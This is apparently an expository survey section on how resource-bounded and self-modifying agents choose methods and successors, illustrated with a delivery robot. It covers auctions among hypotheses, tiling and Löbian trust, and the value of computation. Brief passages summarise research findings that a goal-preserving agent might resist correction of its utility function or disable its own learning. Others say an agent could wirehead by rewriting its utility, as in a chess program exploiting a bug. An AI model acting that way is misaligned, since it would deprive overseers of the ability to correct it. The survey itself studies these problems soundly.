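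None of this helps the robot decide whether to spend an afternoon looking for a planner. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't "think about what to think about". Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that may be are poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

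A logical inductor is a large collection of programs, most of them narrow, and its probabilities come from balancing their buy and sell orders. From outside, it looks like a single reasoner with one set of probabilities. The commenter had expected something like logical induction to make an agent hard to separate into parts.

### Methods that bid for decisions

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note that a logical inductor can't be turned into an agent just by having it estimate the probable results of each action and take the best one. The agent would need to know what would happen if it took actions that it doesn't take. Their theory instead uses only the rewards the agent actually gets.

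Their agent faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option for each decision and attaches a number to it, the reward it *promises*. For every decision, the agent holds an auction among its hypotheses:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent does what the highest bidder recommends.
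3. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance, whether it won or not.

Suppose the robot chooses between two planners each morning. Hypothesis A recommends the first planner and promises 0.6, which is what that planner always earns. Hypothesis B recommends the second planner and promises 0.9, but that planner always earns 0.3. If both start with a wealth of 1.5, and we ignore the allowances for now, the first three mornings go like this:

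| Morning | B's wealth | B's bid | A's bid | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | B | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | B | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | A | 0.6 |

From the third morning on, B can't afford a winning bid, although it still promises 0.9. A's wealth stays the same because its reward always equals its bid.

The allowances give B further chances. In one schedule that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The total of these payments grows without limit, but each payment is smaller than the last, so the waits between tests grow. If B is number 2 and has a test in round 100, it can next outbid A in about round 330, and then in about round 1,100. The robot never gives up on the second planner entirely, which is sensible because the streets might change in a way that suits it.

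The auction is one way to meet a more general standard of rationality with two requirements. In the long run, the agent must not expect more reward on average than it gets. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards from those tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

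Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent does well by several measures. If an efficient program can always find an option with a guaranteed minimum reward, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least the average of those minimums. If an option's payoff is unpredictable to the agent but has a known average, the agent learns to do at least that well. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, it should calculate the digit, but it may not have time. An agent that meets the new standard learns to take the 0.6, though it may choose badly at first.

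The standard also handles a problem in which an agent with complete knowledge of itself cannot choose the best option. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was going to choose, and that the other one paid more. An agent that holds auctions comes to take the 0.5, because a hypothesis that recommends the other option never earns anything when the agent follows it.

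It would be odd, though possible, to describe the auction as the single procedure that makes all the robot's decisions, because the auction contains nothing about parcels or streets. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that meets their standard for all hypotheses within some limit on running time must itself run for longer than that limit. Otherwise one of the hypotheses could calculate the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it. The extra time can grow as slowly as the designer likes, but the agent as a whole can't be one of the methods it compares.

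This theory is easier to satisfy than bounded optimality but guarantees less. Designing a bounded-optimal program is hard in general, while the auction works for any list of hypotheses that a computer can generate. However, the auction guarantees good decisions only in the long run, and a robot that wears out after ten years may not last long enough to benefit.

### Which method earned the result

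A worse problem for self-improvement is that the theory counts only the reward for the present decision, not the effects on later ones. Suppose a hypothesis recommends that the robot spend Monday afternoon looking for a faster planner. If the hypothesis wins the auction, the robot delivers nothing that afternoon and the hypothesis receives a reward close to 0. From Tuesday the robot earns more every morning, but those rewards go to whichever hypotheses recommend using the new planner. The hypothesis that recommended the search can keep its promises only by promising almost nothing, so a hypothesis that recommends ordinary deliveries will outbid it.

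So the basic auction can't favour the choice in nostalgebraist's first parable, however well that choice turns out. A designer could treat a whole month as one decision, but the robot would get only twelve results a year to learn from. Oesterheld and colleagues mention in a footnote that combinatorial auctions, in which bidders bid on combinations, could let the agent optimise across several decisions.

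Abram Demski, one of the three, had written about the general difficulty in his essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019). The problem is how to tell which parts of a complicated system deserve credit or blame for a result. It arises even within a single morning. If the robot comes back twenty minutes late, the route may have been poor, or the sorting routine may have loaded the hospital's parcel behind the bakery's. Timing the two methods separately won't show which was at fault, because the route may be poor only for parcels in that order.

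Trying the methods in different combinations would help, but there are too many combinations. If the robot has ten methods and two versions of each, there are 1,024 combinations, and testing one each morning would take nearly three years. The robot could instead use a model of how its methods affect one another to work out which one is at fault. But it would have to learn the model first, and when the model made a wrong prediction, the robot would have to find out which part of the model was at fault.

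The mail sorter avoids this problem by design, since each letter goes where one method recommended and the result shows whether that method was right. Russell and Subramanian leave cases where one method's quality depends on another's for later work. Bounded optimality does at least define how much credit a method deserves, which is how much worse the whole program would have done without it, but it doesn't give the robot an easy way to find that out.

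### How many methods to keep

Choosing among more methods also takes more work. The mail sorter's designer did this work in advance. In the auction, the agent has to compute a bid for every hypothesis in use, so it limits the computation by starting with a few hypotheses and adding others slowly.

Psychologists often describe human thought as a fast, error-prone system and a slow, accurate one. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual-Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) asked why an agent might have two decision systems, rather than one or many more, when choosing among them takes time and effort. They found that the best number depends on how much the agent's situations vary and on how hard it is to tell which system suits which situation. Under a plausible range of conditions the best number was two, a fast system that doesn't deliberate and a slower, more accurate one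 that does.

The same trade-off would apply in the depot. Suppose each extra planner adds a minute to the time the robot spends deciding which planner to use. If a second planner saves eight minutes a day on average, a third saves two, and a fourth saves thirty seconds, the robot should have three. In piecemeal modification, a robot that finds a better planner and deletes the old one spends no more time choosing than before, but if it keeps the old one for unusual days, it spends a little longer choosing every morning.

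One of a small number of methods might also come to dominate the rest. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, a speculative online essay, describes a hypothetical neural network that learns to play platform games. At first it has only fixed reactions, such as jumping when something flies towards the character. Levels then start to combine rules in new ways, and training produces a small planner that adjusts a few of the reactions. Because the planner can handle unfamiliar levels and the fixed reactions can't, training gradually increases its influence until it controls nearly everything.

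The author expects most of the details to be wrong. But even in this story, the essay describes the winner as a collection of heuristics for training other heuristics, including better ones of its own kind. That isn't a single function in nostalgebraist's sense. According to the essay, this process in people still can't change the mind's most basic concepts or the way the mind builds new ones from them.

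## The view that self-modification is delegation to a successor

On the third view, changing oneself is a lot like hiring someone. If the robot installs a new planner on Monday evening, a slightly different robot drives the route on Tuesday. The Monday robot chooses what the Tuesday robot will be like but can't intervene afterward.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that because the world is large, an agent as it stands may be unable to achieve its goals, perhaps partly because it can't think well enough. But it can improve by making tools, building successors, or just learning and growing. Tools and successors are only worth having if they can do more than the agent could before, which makes delegating to them difficult.

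Economists would recognise delegation to a successor as a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another to act for it. The initial agent has all the power in the sense that it decides exactly what its successor will be, but the successor has all the power in the sense that it is much more intelligent. Demski and Garrabrant compare the situation to royal succession, and to setting up an organisation that will stick to its purpose over time.

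One problem is that an agent may be unable to specify exactly what it wants. The robot may avoid waking a street at five in the morning only because its old planner never started that early. If it now chooses a new planner by total route distance, a weak planner may do no harm, but a powerful one may find a short cut across a school playing field. Demski and Garrabrant discuss such cases under Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we care about once we optimise for it. They add that the failure may not appear until the optimisation is strong.

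Demski and Garrabrant intend this view to cover more than rare and dramatic changes. They see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares your goals and making sure that your own goals stay the same. To an embedded agent, its future self is one more part of the environment. This view has a practical advantage when it is unclear whether a program is part of the agent. Suppose the planner runs on a computer in the depot office, and the robot sends it addresses and gets back routes. It hardly matters whether replacing that program improves the robot or only gives it a better tool, because in either case the robot must decide whether to rely on something more capable than what it had.

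### Relying on choices one cannot predict

If the robot could predict every route a new planner would choose, it would already have the routes and wouldn't need the planner. So the robot must have some other reason to rely on the planner. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem *Vingean reflection*. They say an agent should be able to trust that its future self will use its intelligence to pursue the agent's goals, even if the agent can't predict exactly what that self will do. Their example is someone who plans the drive to a new city but doesn't plan each footstep.

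This problem doesn't arise in standard decision theory, because the theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If such an agent knows that its future self will choose the best action, it can also calculate what that action is. Only a bounded agent can know that the planner is good without knowing that it will take the bridge.

A related question is which of its properties an agent would keep if it could change them. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with them has no motive to change them over time. The word comes from the way a tile repeats across a surface. They divide the agent into agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the opportunity, it wouldn't prefer to modify the later one.

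Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are available. If the robot has a rule against driving through floods and can only keep or delete it, it may keep it, but it may prefer to replace it if it can adopt a rule that accounts for the water's depth. A property also rarely tiles alone. The flood rule will last only if the robot continues to care about dry parcels and to believe that water ruins them.

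### Too little trust and too much

Research on tiling began with agents that rely on proofs. Suppose the robot takes a route only when it has proved from its axioms that the route is safe. It is considering a successor that searches for proofs faster but uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. The successor looks perfectly trustworthy, and the robot might reason as follows:

1. The successor will take a route only if it has proved that the route is safe.
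2. Whatever the successor can prove from these axioms is true.
3. So any route the successor takes will be safe.

The second step fails because of a problem called the Löbian obstacle, which follows from Löb's theorem. The theorem applies to any system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. A robot that had proved the second step for every statement would have proved "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5 is true". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and from that it could prove anything, including that every route is safe. So if the robot's axioms are consistent, it can't complete the argument, and it can't approve a successor that reasons just as it does.

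The robot has to choose the successor before the successor has written any proofs, so it can't check them one at a time first. It also wants a successor partly to avoid that work.

An agent could trust a successor with weaker axioms. As *a simple model of the loebstacle* explains, a simple model of a successor's decisions can't rule out a bad decision unless the successor is in some sense less intelligent than the agent. A robot that accepted only such successors would have weaker axioms after every upgrade. The billion-step agent in the thread under nostalgebraist's essay could perhaps have tolerated this, since it knew how many steps it had left.

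Designers could instead build in more trust, but then the robot may trust its successors too much. Suppose it must have its brakes serviced once, on any day, and is satisfied as long as it can be sure that the service will happen. On Monday, it reasons that the Tuesday robot has the same rule and will make sure the service happens, so it makes deliveries instead. The Tuesday robot reasons the same way about the Wednesday robot. The service never happens, although every day the robot is sure that it will.

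This is the *procrastination paradox*. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that treat future versions of themselves as an ordinary part of the environment. Using a model based on formal logic, it shows that naive designs for such agents can lead to this kind of endless delay.

The example works only because delay doesn't reduce the value of the service. Suppose instead that the service is worth 100 points if it happens today and loses 1 per cent of its value with each day's delay, and the robot insists on getting at least 90. The Monday robot can put the service off only if the Tuesday robot insists on slightly more than 90, and the Tuesday robot only if the Wednesday robot insists on slightly more than that. After eleven days, the required value would exceed 100, the most a service can provide, so the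 robot can't put it off that long.

*Vingean Reflection*, an online essay on open problems in this area, notes that some formal constructions avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, and asks, "What more do we want?" Part of the answer, according to Demski and Garrabrant, is that the results cover only limited decision procedures, such as those of agents that aim for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one.

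### Trust without proofs

Demski and colleagues try another approach, based on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents maximise expected utility and don't need to prove that an action is safe.

They treat an agent's policy as a table that lists the action the agent would take for each possible observation. A self-modifying action changes some of the entries. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged. For example, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could also just pretend to. So for every policy that includes self-modification, there is one without it that leads to the same outward behaviour.

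The first theorem follows almost immediately from the assumption that an agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour. Any self-modifying policy then has an equally good alternative without self-modification, so an agent that chooses its whole table at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that fills in every row in one computation doesn't have to trust a later self to choose well.

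They therefore consider an agent that works out each row separately. Both agents follow versions of *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. But choices made separately can be poorly coordinated. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If at each press it expects its other choice to be red, it should press red, and it will get only $5. This agent would have a reason to modify itself to choose the whole table at once.

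The main theorem assumes that such traps don't arise. It shows that the agent then has no strict preference for modifying itself, even though it knows only the rule by which it will choose its later actions, not the actions themselves. This is a case of Vingean reflection, but it requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The theorem also requires that each self-modifying action change only one row of the table and not force further self-modifications.

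A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows for errors in the agent's estimate of its later choice. If the estimate is off by some amount, self-modification can look better than it should by at most that amount. For the agent to trust itself fully in the end, the error has to shrink to zero as it learns.

Replacing the route planner is a far larger change than changing one row, which may look like the purest form of piecemeal modification. Each possible set of forty addresses is a different observation with its own row, and the new planner would choose a different route for many of them. The table also leaves out the reason for replacing the planner, which is the hour it takes to find a route. In the table, the robot sees the morning's addresses and takes the action in that row immediately, so a faster planner would save no time.

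Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their limits on self-modification are severe and that a realistic theorem would have to deal with agents that haven't worked out all the consequences of what they know. They expect to loosen the limits but not to remove them. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the results. This gives the robot a reason to prefer small changes it can reverse. If it keeps the old planner on its disk for a month, it can compare the two and switch back if necessary.

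### Actions that choose the next policy

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe an agent that can change itself in any way at any time, and ask what it would do with this power. A *policy* in their model is much like Russell and Subramanian's agent function, with the agent's own past actions included in the history. In the usual model, an agent keeps one policy forever. Here, each action has two parts:

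action at step t = (what the agent does in the world, the policy for step t + 1)

The robot might deliver forty parcels and choose the policy that will run tomorrow. If it doesn't want to change, it chooses its current policy again.

Strictly, the agent chooses the name of a policy, which could be a computer program. Names are necessary because each policy has to specify which policy to adopt after every possible history, and there are always more such rules than options. Some policies therefore have no name, so the agent can't adopt them. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its later versions act to maximise it.

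Everitt and colleagues then distinguish three kinds of agent by how they value a change to themselves. Suppose the robot earns 0.8 points a day out of a possible 1, and each day's points count 0.9 times as much as the previous day's. If it doesn't change itself, its deliveries are worth 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8 points. It could instead adopt a utility function that gives it 1 point every day whatever happens. After today's deliveries, it would stay in the depot forever.

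| Kind of agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy expected to act in the future | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | New | Either | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Present | New | 8 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic robot makes the change, because it judges the idle days by the utility function it will have then. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1. The ignorant robot expects its present policy to continue whatever it does, so it doesn't care whether it makes the change. It might damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer. The realistic robot foresees that it would stop delivering parcels, and it judges this by the utility function it has now. It calculates

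value of an action = expected utility now + 0.9 × expected value of what the new policy does next

with its present utility function in both terms.

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is the best possible by this calculation, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen perfectly so far and is about to adopt a policy that would make a bad choice after some observation. In the model, every observation has a probability above zero, so this policy has a lower expected value than the original. The agent could have kept the original, so adopting the worse policy can't be a perfect choice.

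The guarantee covers only the histories the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy could act terribly in a situation the agent never gets into.

Hibbard had already proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He required an agent to modify itself only if this strictly increased value, and asked why it would "go to the effort" for no improvement. Everitt and colleagues don't need this requirement. Their agent's changes do no harm even if it chooses at random between equally good options, although their model assumes that a change takes no effort.

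An agent that keeps its goals can also cause problems, and Everitt and colleagues list three. If a programmer had made a mistake in the robot's utility function, a realistic robot would resist correction. If the designers wanted its utility function to change as it learned more about what customers want, it might modify itself to stop learning. It might also stop trying unfamiliar streets, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

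The theorem doesn't help the robot much with its planner. Later policies are as good as the first but no better, because the first was already the best. Everitt and colleagues argue against designing utility functions that penalize every self-modification, because some may be beneficial, such as one that speeds up computation and leaves behaviour essentially the same. But their agents choose each action without delay, so the time saved by a faster planner has no value in the model.

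It isn't even clear that replacing the planner counts as self-modification. In *Q-learning*, a program revises its estimates of how good each action is as it receives rewards, which changes its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues say that such a program doesn't modify its policy. A single policy can cover everything the program does as it learns, just as the robot's agent function already covers its change of planner. Yet they count a Gödel machine as modifying its policy when it rewrites its code, though its original program also determined when it would do so. Replacing the robot's planner could count as modifying its policy or not, depending on which part of its software an engineer calls the policy.

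*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) extends the model to agents that choose imperfectly and raises a deeper problem. An embedded agent has no clear boundary with its environment, so it may be impossible even to define self-modification. The paper keeps the agent separate from its environment and gives it special actions for changing itself, at least until a better theory exists.

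### How the assumptions fit the robot

The work on delegation makes five assumptions that matter for the robot. No single work makes all of them in full.

| Assumption | Who makes it | The robot that replaces only its planner |
|---|---|---|
| There is one agent before the change and another after it | Everitt and colleagues, at every step; Demski and Garrabrant, as a way to state the problem | True if it replaces a file one evening, less clear if it adjusts the planner a little each day |
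| A change can reach the whole policy | Everitt and colleagues; Tětek and colleagues | False, since the sorting routine and scheduler stay the same |
| Finding and making a change costs nothing | Everitt and colleagues; Demski and colleagues | False, since it loses an afternoon of deliveries |
| The agent chooses perfectly, given its beliefs | Everitt and colleagues; Demski and colleagues | False, since it stops planning after an hour with whatever route it has |
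| Trust is the main difficulty | Demski and Garrabrant; Demski and colleagues | Partly true, depending on how easily it can check the new planner's routes |

Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate what an agent can change. If an agent that can make any change makes no harmful ones, then one with fewer options should be safe too. This is a reasonable way to study harm, but it doesn't work for benefits. A robot that can change only its planner may be no more likely to damage itself than one that can change anything, but it may be unable to fix a bad sorting routine.

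Tětek and colleagues add that the difference between limited and unlimited change may shrink over time. A robot that replaces its planner this year and its sorting routine next year might eventually have none of its original methods. Some researchers would rather keep part of the agent fixed. One reader, commenting on *seeking collaborators*, Demski's post about his tiling research, preferred to assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while letting the object-level system become very powerful. The reader thought this might make it easier to show that the system would have desirable properties. A robot with a permanent scheduler and replaceable planners would be a simple example.

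The omitted search time is hard to account for. Even if a designer treats the afternoon's search as an ordinary action, during which the robot delivers no parcels, a perfect optimiser that can adopt any program already knows which planner would serve it best. It would install that planner immediately and skip the search. To give it a reason to search, the designer would have to make it uncertain about the results of its own computations, and it would then no longer be the perfect optimiser that the theorem requires. Tětek and colleagues show that even small errors of choice can undo the theorem's guarantee.

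How much trust the robot needs depends on what it changes. It can run a new planner on last month's addresses, compare the routes with the old ones, and look for playing fields on the map. It can tell whether a route is shorter than yesterday's, even though it can't easily tell whether it is the shortest possible. If the new planner does badly on Thursday, the robot can switch back to the old one on Friday. A new scheduler would be much harder to check, because the scheduler controls how much processor time the checks get. The delegation view therefore suits changes to the methods that judge other methods better than most changes to a route planner. Demski and Garrabrant treat conflict between an agent and its own parts separately, as subsystem alignment.

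Trust also matters only once the robot has a candidate successor. In nostalgebraist's first parable, the agent has no new algorithm to assess. It must decide whether to look for one, how long to look, and whether to spend the time on another method instead. The work on tiling doesn't answer these questions, and an agent could satisfy every condition in it without ever looking for an improvement. It could also make the opposite mistake. In the third parable, a predator eats the agent even though each version might have been right to trust the next one's goals and reasoning.

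The programme's starting point allows it to consider effort, since Demski and Garrabrant begin with an agent that can't think well enough for its task. Whether researchers do so depends largely on what they take the simplest embedded agent to be. In an online discussion of embedded agency, one participant pictured the universe as a giant circuit, and the agent as a finite piece of it that takes in information, calculates for a while and outputs a single decision. This participant didn't deny that agents persist and improve, but thought that a theory of single decisions should come first, just as people understood that cats pursue goals long before they knew anything about how cats evolved.

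Another participant thought of an agent more as a flow through a fluid. An agent that doesn't know all the consequences of its beliefs may get any particular decision wrong, but it should improve over time. On this account, learning how to act is part of the theory from the start, and delegation to later versions of oneself is one of its central problems.

In the single-decision picture, the robot has no reason to look for a better planner, because the afternoon's search helps only on the fifth morning. The second picture includes that morning, but its standard is the robot's long-run performance. The robot still needs a way to decide when to stop looking on Monday afternoon, when there are parcels on the shelf and it has no new planner yet.

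## Whether the gain from improving a method can be foreseen

On Monday afternoon, the robot has to choose between more searching and more deliveries before it knows what more searching would find. I. J. Good gave a standard for such choices, *type II rationality*, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted by Russell and Subramanian). Type I rationality, the ordinary kind, ignores them.

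Good applied the idea to chess in 1968. A chess program can look further along different lines of play, but each look uses time on its clock. Good proposed that the program look wherever doing so was likely to improve its choice of move the most (recounted in *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012).

### What one more calculation is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into a formula for the *value of computation*, which Schut and Wooldridge (2002) explain in their review *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*. At any moment the agent has a default action, the one it would take if it stopped thinking. If it will act as soon as a computation ends, then

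value of the computation = expected utility of the action it will then choose − expected utility of the default action − cost of the time taken

Suppose the robot roughly estimates that its trip will take 60 minutes over the bridge and 62 through the tunnel, so it will take the bridge by default. A more careful calculation would show that the tunnel takes either 56 minutes or 68, with equal probability. If the answer is 56, the robot switches to the tunnel and saves four minutes. If it is 68, the robot takes the bridge as it would have anyway. The calculation therefore saves two minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes one minute but not if it takes three. If the only possible answers were 61 and 63, the calculation would save nothing, because the robot would take the bridge in either case.

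The stopping rule follows from the formula. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, then uses the result to revalue the remaining ones. When none has a value above zero, it stops and takes its default action.

Some computations are useful only in combination with others, which makes them hard to value. An exact value would have to account for every series of computations that might follow and the probability of each. Russell and Wefald instead used the *single-step assumption*, which values each computation as if it were the last. They showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that this assumption is untenable in general. Still, their program for the board game Othello, which relied on it, soundly beat a standard search program and examined far fewer positions than that program did, though both judged positions in the same way.

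The shortcut of valuing each computation as if it were the last tends to make an agent stop too early. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation might not make her confident enough to leave a city's people where they are, but two or three might. If she values the first simulation as if it were the last, she will judge it worthless and never run it.

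### Thinking as a series of choices

Hay and colleagues give an exact version of the problem. They use a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of a series of choices in which each choice has a cost or reward and leads to a new state with a certain probability. The states in such a model are usually situations in the world. In a *metalevel* decision process, they are states of the agent's own deliberation:

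- The state is the list of results from all the computations so far.
- The agent can perform another computation or stop.
- Each computation costs a fixed amount, c.
- When the agent stops, it receives the expected utility of the action that now looks best.

The best policy is the one with the highest value of

expected utility of the final choice − c × expected number of computations

Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under this policy is at most the *value of perfect information* divided by c. The value of perfect information is what the agent would gain on average if it learned the truth immediately and without computing anything. For the tunnel, this gain is two minutes. If the robot had to learn about the tunnel from imperfect simulations that took six seconds each, it would run at most twenty of them on average under the best policy.

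On a particular morning the robot might run many more simulations. For example, one planner might find a good route on half of all mornings, while a rival does so on either a third or two-thirds of them. If each simulation of the rival takes a suitable amount of time, the best policy is to keep simulating until its successes and failures differ by two. But successes and failures might alternate for a long time, and after each pair the robot is exactly as uncertain as it was at the start. If simulating was the right choice at the start, it still is, even if the time already used is worth more than the robot could gain by choosing the better planner.

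Hay and colleagues also distinguish thinking about an option from trying it out. A delivery robot that tests a bad planner on real parcels makes late deliveries, so it has a reason to avoid planners that look bad. Testing a planner on last month's addresses takes the same time whether the planner is good or bad. Game-playing programs often use rules designed for real trials to choose what to simulate. According to Hay and colleagues, such rules neglect options that look poor at first and provide no way to decide when to stop.

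### A gain on every later route

The value of computation, as defined so far, applies to a single upcoming decision. Russell and Subramanian note that Good and the economist Herbert Simon, who began the study of bounded rationality, both seem to have sought the right amount of thought for each decision separately. By that standard, a four-hour search for a planner that saves less than an hour on Tuesday is a mistake. But the planner will also save time every morning after that, so the robot has to add up the gains.

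Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, do this for an agent that can spend time looking for a better way to solve a problem before solving it. They value this ability over the agent's whole life:

lifetime value = length of life × problems per unit of time × average gain per problem

The average accounts for how often each kind of problem arises. The formula assumes that the solution to one problem doesn't much affect the next, and for simplicity it gives later gains the same weight as early ones. Their agent searches afresh for a better approach to each problem. The robot has an advantage because it searches for a planner once and can then use it on every route.

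Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose each route now has a hundred stops. The present planner needs 1,000,000 steps per route and a better one would need 10,000, so each route would take 990,000 fewer steps. The robot thinks a search has a 5 per cent chance of finding the better planner. Then

worth of the search = chance of success × routes left × steps saved per route

With 1,000 routes left, the search is worth up to 49.5 million steps, about as many as the robot now uses on fifty routes. With ten routes left, it is worth up to 495,000 steps, about half as many as the robot now uses on one route.

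A search that takes as many steps as four routes is worthwhile with 1,000 routes left if its chance of success is above about 0.4 per cent. With ten routes left, the chance would have to be above 40 per cent. A robot with many routes left therefore doesn't need a good estimate of the chance, because it should search whether the chance is one in twenty or one in a hundred.

This partly answers the question in *embedded self justification or something like that*. The agent in the first parable could not have known that it would find a faster algorithm almost immediately, but it could have known that looking for one was a good bet. With a 5 per cent chance of success, nineteen out of twenty agents that made the same bet would find nothing, though their decision might have been just as good.

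The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop looking. Suppose its 5 per cent chance comes from three ideas for a planner, at most one of which will work. Each idea takes 2 million steps to test, and 1,000 routes remain.

| Idea | Chance at the start | Chance after the earlier ideas fail | Worth of testing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 4% | 39.6 million steps |
| Second | 0.9% | 0.94% | 9.3 million steps |
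| Third | 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.0 million steps |

The robot should test the first idea and, if that fails, the second. If both fail, it should go back to delivering parcels, because the third test would take twice as much time as it is worth. Valuing one step at a time works here because each idea is useful alone. If the robot had to write a new map reader before it could test any of them, the map reader would save no time by itself, and a robot that valued each step separately would never start writing it.

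### Deadlines and predators

These sums treat a step of computing as equally costly at any time of day. When the robot is in a hurry, a step costs more. Horvitz and Breese model an answer that improves quickly at first and then more slowly, with the value

1 − e^(−kt) − ct

after t seconds of thought, where k is the speed of improvement and c is the cost of each second's delay. The best time to stop is ln(k/c)/k, leaving aside the small cost of calculating it. With k at 0.1 and c at 0.04, this is 9.16 seconds. If the cost of delay doubles, the best time falls to 2.23 seconds, less than a quarter of what it was, and the net value of thinking falls from 0.23 to 0.02. Once c reaches 0.1, the agent shouldn't think at all.

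With a strict deadline, an answer has its full value until a certain moment and none afterwards. Breese and Horvitz (1990), in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, show that the agent should then choose how long to spend improving its approach so as to maximise its chance of finishing before the deadline. Suppose the robot must leave in 1.5 million steps and its present planner needs a million. It can search for a new planner for up to 500,000 steps and still have time to finish a route with the present one. Even if searching longer gave it a 10 per cent chance of finding the new planner in time, it would be giving up a certain route for that chance.

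The new planner would still be valuable on the next thousand mornings, so the robot can continue the search after its deliveries. A deadline for one route has more effect on when the robot should search than on whether it should.

A predator can prevent all the later routes too. If the robot has a one-in-ten chance of being destroyed after each route, it can expect to plan only about ten more, however long its makers built it to last. The search is then worth about 495,000 steps, as it was with ten routes left.

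Searching may also be dangerous, as it was for the agent in the third parable, which stood still while it thought. Suppose each route is worth 2 million steps more than it takes to plan, and the robot has a 2 per cent chance of being destroyed during the search. With 1,000 routes left, it risks losing 2 billion steps' worth of deliveries, which reduces the value of the search from 49.5 million steps to about 8.5 million. If the chance is 3 per cent, the robot shouldn't search at all, even if the search takes no time. Having more routes left doesn't help, because the possible loss grows in proportion to the possible gain.

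### When the chance of success is unknown

The robot may not know whether its chance of finding a better planner is one in twenty or one in a million. It can still limit its losses with a simple rule. For every step it spends planning routes with its present planner, it spends one step searching for a better one, until it finds one or has no more routes to plan.

The robot will then spend at most twice as many steps as it would have spent if it had known everything in advance. This guarantee depends on three conditions. The search must either succeed after a fixed number of steps, which the robot doesn't know, or never succeed. Delay must do no harm, and only one method can be in question.

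To see why the guarantee holds, let W be the number of steps the present planner would need for all the remaining routes, and let S be the number of search steps needed to find the better planner.

1. If S is at least W, the routes run out before the search can pay off. The robot spends W steps on routes and at most W on searching. With hindsight it would have skipped the search and spent W, so it has spent at most twice the best total.
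2. If S is less than W, the robot spends S steps on routes and S on searching, then plans the remaining routes with the new planner. With hindsight it might have searched first, which would have cost S steps plus fast planning for every route. Twice that is more than the robot spent. Or it might have skipped the search and spent W. The robot spent 2S steps and then less than W − S, which is less than 2W in total.

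The robot doesn't need to know W, S or the speed of the new planner. With the same two planners as before, the totals are:

| Search needed | Routes left | Best total with hindsight | Total under the rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million steps | 1,000 | 14 million | 18 million | 1.3 |
| 50 million steps | 1,000 | 60 million | 109.5 million | 1.8 |
| 4 million steps | 10 | 4.1 million | 8.1 million | 2.0 |
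| Never succeeds | 1,000 | 1,000 million | 2,000 million | 2.0 |

A robot that never searched would use 1,000 million steps in the first case, about seventy times the best total. In the last case, a robot that planned no routes until it had a better planner would never make a delivery.

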